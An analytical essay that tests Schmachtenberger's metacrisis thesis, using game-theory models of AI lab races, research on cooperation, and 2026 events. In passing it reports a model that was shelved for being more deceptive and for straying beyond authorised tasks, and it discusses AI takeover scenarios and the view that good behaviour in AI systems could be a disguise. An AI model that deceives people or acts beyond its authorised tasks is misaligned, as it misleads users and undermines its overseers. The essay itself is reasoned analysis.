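An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary machine that, when told to make paperclips, turns the whole world into them. Schmachtenberger told Boeree that such a machine already exists. According to the notes in *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, he described global capitalism as a superintelligence that converts labour, ideas and nature into capital, with capital in place of paperclips.

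Schmachtenberger told Hagens that the market rewards some people for finding new ways to turn the world into money, and others for exploiting what the first group finds. Computer scientists would call the first job search and the second optimisation. In his view, this system is intelligent because it achieves goals, and general because it can pursue any profitable goal. It runs on human brains as well as processors. Near the end of their conversation, however, he said they had not finished answering whether the market is a superintelligence.

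The novelist Ted Chiang had put forward a version of this idea in 2017, arguing that runaway capitalism was the real danger and superintelligent AI a distraction. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that capitalism and such an AI both optimise for one thing and ignore the rest of what people value, but observed that evolution does the same for reproduction and politics for getting elected. A resemblance this broad can't establish that the market is an agent, or that an AI would be no worse.

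A market differs from a paperclip machine in two important ways. The machine would choose its actions by predicting how many paperclips they would yield, but nothing in a market chooses actions to raise the total amount of capital. Firms undercut one another and compete their profits away, whereas a single agent that wanted capital would merge them into one monopoly. The market also depends on people to work and buy, and they can strike, legislate or stop buying, while a capable enough AI might not need anyone. Schmachtenberger mostly uses the comparison to warn about narrow measures of success, and it works well for that, but it is no guide to how an AI would behave.

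### Misalignment without rivals

The comparison also conflates competition with the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. The two problems need different solutions. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and that with today's methods and understanding a superhuman one would be a death sentence. His argument doesn't depend on competition, because a single lab with unlimited time could still build a system that it misunderstood.

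A rivalry could also remain as dangerous as ever even if engineers solved the alignment problem. Two armies might have AI systems that obey their generals perfectly, and use them to destroy each other.

At one point, Schmachtenberger lists runaway AI as a risk separate from AI's role as an accelerant. He then argues that only a group devoted to "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could safely build increasingly general AI, because any group with a narrower aim would build that aim into the machine. But engineers with good intentions may still not know how to build those intentions into a machine, and he claims only that such a group could "possibly" succeed. In *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, NonZeroSumJames goes further and defines the whole metacrisis as a massive coordination problem. Perfect coordination would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but they might still not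 solve it.

Competition makes the technical problem harder mainly by leaving less time to solve it. The former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo combines both problems in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China could end with misaligned AI taking over, as *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* explains.

### Two labs and three games

How hard it is to slow down depends on what each competitor expects to gain by racing. Suppose two labs can each develop a system carefully or fast. The table gives one lab's score for each combination of choices under three sets of assumptions, each corresponding to a named game in game theory.

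| Game | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | One races, the other holds back |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both are careful, or both race |

Schmachtenberger's two tribes beside the forest face a prisoner's dilemma, and so do two competing AI labs. Each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by not racing.

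Chicken differs only in that both labs are ruined if they both race. If its rival is racing, a lab now does best by being careful, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Schmachtenberger has this kind of game in mind when he tells Hagens that nuclear deterrence works by ensuring that "winning equals losing". Chicken is still dangerous, because each lab would like to convince the other that it will never slow down, and both may succeed.

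In the stag hunt, a lab that races alone wins a hazardous prize worth less than shared safety. Neither lab gains by switching alone, whether both are careful or both are racing. A lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 3*p* from care and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. Both labs can therefore stay careful without any punishment for racing, provided they trust each other enough.

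Which game the labs are in can depend on how dangerous they think the technology is. Take the prisoner's dilemma scores, and suppose that each lab that races has an independent chance *r* of causing a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. The expected scores become:

fast against careful = 4 × (1 − r)

careful against fast = 1 × (1 − r)

both fast = 2 × (1 − r)²

If *r* is below 25%, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 25% and 50% the game is a stag hunt, and above 50% care is always better. These thresholds depend on the invented scores, but they show why people who agree that there is a race can disagree about whether anyone can stop it.

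They also support Schmachtenberger's point about optimists. Suppose one lab puts *r* at 10% and the other at 40%. The optimistic lab races whatever the other does. The worried lab knows this, and by its own estimate it scores 0.72 by racing too and 0.6 by holding back, so it joins a race that it considers very dangerous. A lab has even more reason to race if it believes, as Schmachtenberger says many do, that losing would be as bad as extinction. It then scores 0 for being careful against a racer, so it should race against one at any risk short of certainty. Even that lab would do better to be careful if it thought *r* was above 25% and could be sure that its rival was careful too.

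### What researchers have found about races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made the best-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the first to finish determines whether disaster follows. More teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. The risk also rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

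That finding concerns information about how advanced a rival is, so it seems to count against only part of the openness that Schmachtenberger recommends. Information about how careful a rival is can have the opposite effect, as the stag hunt shows. An agreement that lets inspectors check safety practices might therefore work better than one that makes every lab's progress public.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, examines how labs could change the game. It identifies five conditions that favour cooperation. Four correspond to the scores in the table: a large shared benefit when everyone is careful, little to gain by defecting, little to lose if someone else defects, and a heavy shared loss if everyone defects. The fifth is trust. Policies can target each condition separately. For example, liability for accidents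 reduces what a lab gains by being reckless.

Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions people use to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival might go to war to stop the project, and the winner might lose control of the system anyway. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are less hopeful about trust. They predict that states will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. That threat would also lower the reward for racing alone, though a mistaken attack could start a war.

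The journalist Robert Wright told Lawfare that presenting AI as a race with China is self-defeating. This could be true if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Officials who keep announcing a race could then start one that neither side wanted.

### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger calls his alternative to the race the third attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends towards, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. He thinks civilization is heading for one of two others, catastrophe or dystopia. In the dystopia, somebody gains enough control to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can restrain whoever holds it. He expects AI to make such control far easier, since it can read everyone's messages and even track people through a room by how their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal.

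Schmachtenberger told Hagens that AI might replace the market by calculating every hidden cost, but that whoever ran the system would have unchecked power. The third attractor has to avoid both dangers. It would be a new way for large numbers of people to make decisions together, with checks and balances, and AI would support it as the printing press supported democracy. Green Pill's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* adds that it should make the world "antifragile", meaning shocks would strengthen it.

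This is a list of requirements, and Schmachtenberger has not shown that anything pulls civilization towards a system that meets them. Whether anything would probably depends on which game the labs are playing. In the stag hunt, mutual care is already an attractor, because labs that reach it have no reason to leave and need only enough inspection to reassure one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual care becomes an attractor only once some authority changes the payoffs. The stronger the temptation to race, the more power that authority needs, and the closer it comes to the dystopia he wants to avoid.

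Others have proposed more specific ways out. Boeree argued in a TED talk that past treaties prove people can escape such traps, and she praised Anthropic's policy of tightening its safeguards as its models improve, according to *ted talk on moloch and ai*. Kokotajlo's team has followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the plan would replace the race with about a decade of slower and more transparent development, to give researchers time to work on alignment and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power. The plan addresses both of Schmachtenberger's fears, but it would keep existing states and companies in place and have them slow down, a much smaller change than replacing the market.

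### Racing and restraint in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. Solnit (2026) quotes his statement in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that executives who sounded calm in public expressed fear in private. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the prediction of extinction but thinks it may help the movement against the big technology companies.

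Coxon had worked inside both firms, which makes this good evidence that they are moving faster than some of their own researchers think safe. The private fear also fits Schmachtenberger's account of people who feel unable to stop. But this evidence doesn't show what either company would do if it were sure the other would slow down, so it fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

Later that month OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A company at the front of the race therefore accepted a delay while its rivals kept working,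 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides caution. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding the model back also suited OpenAI's commercial interest, because customers have little use for a model that deceives them. A dangerous model that was still popular and profitable would be a harder test.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Fierce competitors can evidently agree to withhold the details of a dangerous discovery. But the conditions for agreement were unusually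 good, because neither company had much to gain by publishing and both depend on the same internet. They also made no promise to build less capable models. Because they made their discoveries separately, one company would still have found such weaknesses if the other had stopped its research.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these were, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. Both governments now say publicly that they share a risk, and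 any agreement has to start from that. Schmachtenberger's worry about secret cheating on arms treaties still applies, because the two governments have announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no inspections and no limit on how powerful their systems may become.

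## Can the claim be shown false?

OpenAI's delay and the talks between Washington and Beijing are evidence against Schmachtenberger only if his claim rules such things out, and it is hard to tell whether it does. He told Rutt that without anti-rivalrous systems "the human experiment as we know it is finite in duration". He also agreed with Rutt's summary of his view, that humanity will end "relatively soon" unless it fixes its basic design. But he did not say how many years that meant, how much harm the planet can take, or how to measure harm or rivalry.

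Without those details, a supporter has an answer to any evidence. If civilization survives another century, the supporter can say that it has not collapsed yet. If a disaster happens, they can say that somebody involved was competing with somebody else. If rivals cooperate, as governments did over CFCs, they can say that the agreement was partial or the problem was unusually easy. Each answer may be correct in a particular case, but if all of them are allowed, no event could show the claim false, which makes it what philosophers of science call unfalsifiable. No critic seems to have made this whole case against Schmachtenberger, so it is a reconstruction that goes beyond the narrower published criticisms.

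Part of the difficulty is that no finite record can contradict the claim that every rivalrous civilization eventually collapses. The same is true of the claim that everyone eventually dies, but people rightly believe that one because billions of people have died, at ages that insurers can predict. There is only one global civilization with advanced technology, and it still exists. Earlier civilizations fell without exponential technology, so they are poor evidence about what happens when rivals acquire it.

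### What critics and defenders have said

The anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne host Decoding the Gurus, a podcast about popular thinkers whom they regard as self-declared gurus. In *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022), they criticized a conversation of 2 hours and 40 minutes in which the three men discussed "sensemaking", roughly the skill of working out what is true. Wheal replied that December in *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022). The first episode's show notes mock the vague language, comparing an attempt to define "sensemaking" to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. They don't mention rivalry, but vagueness also makes the claim about rivalry hard to test.

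Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, came closer to the objection. In a January 2023 post, *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, one member asked why a community so concerned with existential risk had ignored Schmachtenberger. A sceptic replied that the metacrisis seemed to be a bundle of ideas the community already had, such as Moloch and "inadequate equilibria", meaning bad situations that nobody can improve alone. The sceptic wanted specific solutions to specific problems, each with good evidence, a clear mechanism and enough feedback to see whether it was working. Approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, would qualify, because a city can adopt it and look at the results.

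Another member had skimmed a Consilience Project essay that urges designers to analyse a technology's indirect effects while developing it. This member found the optimism unjustified because the essay didn't acknowledge how hard such effects are to predict. Schmachtenberger himself says they are nearly impossible to predict, so he should doubt the proposal too. A third member pointed out that dangers can make one another worse without having a common cause.

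The most persistent defender replied that isolated fixes, even those that save lives, achieve little if the systems that keep everyone alive are failing. The defender called the framework "powerfully predictive" and gave trust as an example, arguing that a shortage of trust holds back work on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, so a way to build trust among large numbers of people would help with all three. Another supporter conceded that many metacrisis projects, including a campaign for truthful media that this supporter was working on, have no clear measure of success.

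The sceptic's standard is fair for choosing where to send money, but it favours problems small enough for a trial. Being familiar also doesn't make an idea wrong. The sceptic's request for a number of years was more damaging, because the defender could answer it and Schmachtenberger has not. The defender put the chance that civilization permanently loses its advanced capacities at 50% within 30 years, 80% within 50 and 95% within 100.

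With dates attached, survival becomes evidence. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at only 5% every 30 years, and an onlooker starts out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right. The onlooker should then update as follows:

new odds on the pessimist = old odds × (pessimist's chance of survival ÷ optimist's chance of survival)

After 30 years without collapse, the odds that the pessimist is right fall from 1 to 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. After 100 years they fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.06. Survival gradually weakens a forecast only if the forecast gives dates.

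### Rival diagnoses of the same disasters

*Metacrisis* describes other writers who trace the same crises to different causes. Three of them, writing as David J. Temple, blame a "global intimacy disorder" that leads people to treat one another and nature as instruments. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell blame modern beliefs, such as individualism and faith in material progress. Hagens points to brains that evolved to seek status and quick rewards. After an oil spill or an arms race, each of these theories fits the facts about as well as rivalry does, so such events give no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

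Admirers also disagree about what success would look like. *Towards Game B* praises Schmachtenberger's emphasis on redesigning society, but argues that the new kind of society already exists and meets his requirements. Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that no full prototype exists. If he and an admirer can disagree about whether the remedy is already in place, the requirements are too loose to show whether it works.

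### A parallel dispute about AI

In a similar dispute about a different argument, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI by anything like present methods would produce a superintelligence with alien goals, which would kill everyone while pursuing them. The three critics have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, people accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

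They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and don't demand an actual murderous superintelligence as evidence. Without such predictions, they argue, good behaviour can always be explained as a disguise. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

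One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that logical arguments are evidence too, because dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, in which case its absence from weaker ones would prove little. Another complained that the essay attacks the book's version of the argument when better versions exist. A superintelligence whose goals differed from other people's would be dangerous even if they were recognisably human goals.

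It is reasonable to ask Schmachtenberger for earlier predictions. The first reply helps him less than it helps Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a kind of system that nobody has built yet. Rivalry and improving technology have existed together for centuries, so if one multiplies the harm done by the other, milder effects should already be measurable. Schmachtenberger gives many examples of harm from competition, but he has not shown that harm rises with competition when other things stay equal.

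### Do three causes cover every risk?

Some of his individual statements are easier to test. He told Rutt that he could prove his list of three causes complete, so that "there are no risks that are not a result of those things", though the proof would take longer than they had. A single counterexample would refute this. For example, a patient government might fund vaccine research at the only laboratory of its kind in the world, with nobody racing to publish, sell or arm. If a filter failed and a pathogen escaped and killed millions, ending rivalry could not have prevented the accident, because no rivalry was involved.

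Schmachtenberger could reply that the filter failed because of another cause on his list, that breaking things is easier than building them. But this is equally true when the filter works, so it can't explain the failure. Nobody can remove this cause either. Rutt called the second law of thermodynamics "the one law that you can't repeal". The list can be complete only if it includes something this general, and a list that general does little to help people decide what to fix.

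Real accidents are harder to classify. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above. The laboratory was due to close, and its scientists were hurrying to finish their experiments. One person could blame the escape on poor containment, and another could blame it on competition for scientific credit. A fair test would have two people classify a list of accidents separately, using rules written beforehand, and compare their answers. If they often disagreed, "caused by rivalry" would not yet have a definite meaning.

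### Is safety analysis NP-hard?

Schmachtenberger compares safety analysis to an NP-hard problem and invention to a polynomial one. These terms have exact meanings. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*². NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody has proved that NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method.

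To show that a problem is NP-hard, a mathematician defines it exactly and then finds a reduction, a fast way to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into it. Schmachtenberger does neither, but a toy version of the problem is easy to build. In it, the world is described by *n* yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the river is in flood or the operator is asleep, and a logical formula is true whenever a machine does harm. Deciding whether any combination of conditions makes the formula true is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Thirty conditions allow more than a billion combinations.

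So far this supports him, but the conditions could instead be design choices, with the formula true whenever the machine works. Finding a working design is then the satisfiability problem again, and inventing the machine is as hard as checking it. His contrast between inventing and checking therefore depends on how the problems are defined.

A simpler contrast still holds, because an inventor needs one design that works, while a safety analyst has to rule out every circumstance in which it does harm. That is a good reason to expect unpleasant surprises. Rutt agreed with Schmachtenberger's conclusion but gave a different reason, that small errors in measuring a complex system grow until prediction fails. Faster computers might help analysts check more circumstances, but they would do little to stop those errors from growing. Historians could test the simpler claim by comparing what inventors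 expected of their machines with what happened, separately for intended effects and side effects.

### The China forecast

Schmachtenberger did forecast in 2019 that "the China strategy" of total surveillance would stifle innovation, and that the system would "inexorably collapse" as a result.

Seven years later, China is close behind the United States in AI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies are adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap and work well, according to a report by two Republican committee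 chairs covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

This counts against any version of the forecast in which China would be failing by now, but Schmachtenberger gave no deadline. He could also say that China never fully adopted the strategy, since its AI companies compete hard with one another in markets. He had told Rutt that markets innovate better than governments. And he could argue that staying a few months behind a leader is easier than leading, because copying is easier than inventing.

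These replies are reasonable, but together they make the forecast almost impossible to disprove. A defender could blame control if China stagnates, and say that China wasn't controlled enough to count if it thrives. A better test would compare industries within China. If tight control stifles invention, industries the state directs most closely should fall behind those where firms compete freely, and economists could look for that difference now.

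He also told Rutt that 3% to 5% of people in developed countries test as sociopaths, against 30% of top executives at Fortune 500 companies. He attributed the difference to hierarchies, which he said attract and reward such people. For *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers whom companies had picked for development. About 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, a closely related diagnosis. That was well above the rate in their comparison group from the general population, which supports the direction of his claim, but far below 30%. Chief executives may differ from the managers in the study.

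### Warnings that can't wait for a test

A set of ideas can be useful even if no single observation would refute it. Biologists use natural selection to produce testable hypotheses, but they don't expect one anomalous fossil to overturn the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by whether it keeps predicting new facts or only explains old ones. Schmachtenberger's record is mixed by that standard. In 2019 he warned of disinformation customised for each individual, which anyone with a chatbot can now produce, although Cambridge Analytica had already tried to target voters by personality. He also expected such disinformation to make coordination impossible, but governments still reach agreements.

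Nor can people wait for proof that a catastrophe is coming if they would not survive it. A town below a cracked dam should leave before engineers agree on the date of the collapse. In the simplest form of this reasoning, a precaution is worth taking if

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the precaution

When a possible loss is enormous, even a small reduction in its probability justifies a large expense. But there must be some reason to think that each particular precaution works. Inspecting laboratories is cheap and easy to reverse, while abolishing private property is neither and could cause a disaster of its own if the diagnosis were wrong.

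Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the danger of harmful remedies "response risk" and urge researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They criticise a different school, which hopes advanced technology will bring about a vast and happy future, but one of the assumptions they question is technological determinism, the idea that technology advances whatever people decide. Schmachtenberger makes the same assumption when he says that nobody can stop exponential technology.

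### Observations that would count

A more precise version of Schmachtenberger's claim might be that over the next 20 years, competition will increase the harm from powerful technologies, and rules that leave the competitors in place will not reverse the increase. He has not endorsed this wording, but some outcomes would contradict it. The last row below gives a test of his remedy.

| What to observe | Result in his favour | Result against him |
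|---|---|---|
| Accidents per experiment in similar laboratories | More where competition is fiercer | No difference |
| Treaties on technologies that are cheap and easy to hide | Most members cheat | Inspections keep use low for decades |
| Companies that adopt a stricter safety culture in an unchanged market | They lose customers or abandon the culture | They keep both |
| Communities that share property and open their accounts | They solve problems that outsiders can't, and outsiders join them | They fall behind, or outsiders use their methods to compete |

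None of these tests requires a catastrophe. The third would also help distinguish Schmachtenberger's view from that of Pollock and Bell, who think beliefs are more fundamental than incentives and should therefore expect a real change of culture to last longer than he expects it to.

Commercial aviation counts against the sharper version of the claim. Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding had fallen from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Regulators hold every airline to safety rules, and investigators learn from each crash. Matthew Barnett and his co-authors expect AI to become safer in the same way, through repeated trial and correction. Schmachtenberger's best reply is that a crash kills hundreds of people and the rest can learn from it, while an engineered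 pandemic might leave no one to learn. Research on dangerous pathogens is therefore a harder test than aviation. Inspectors could begin that test by recording every escape and near miss, and how many rival laboratories were doing the same work.
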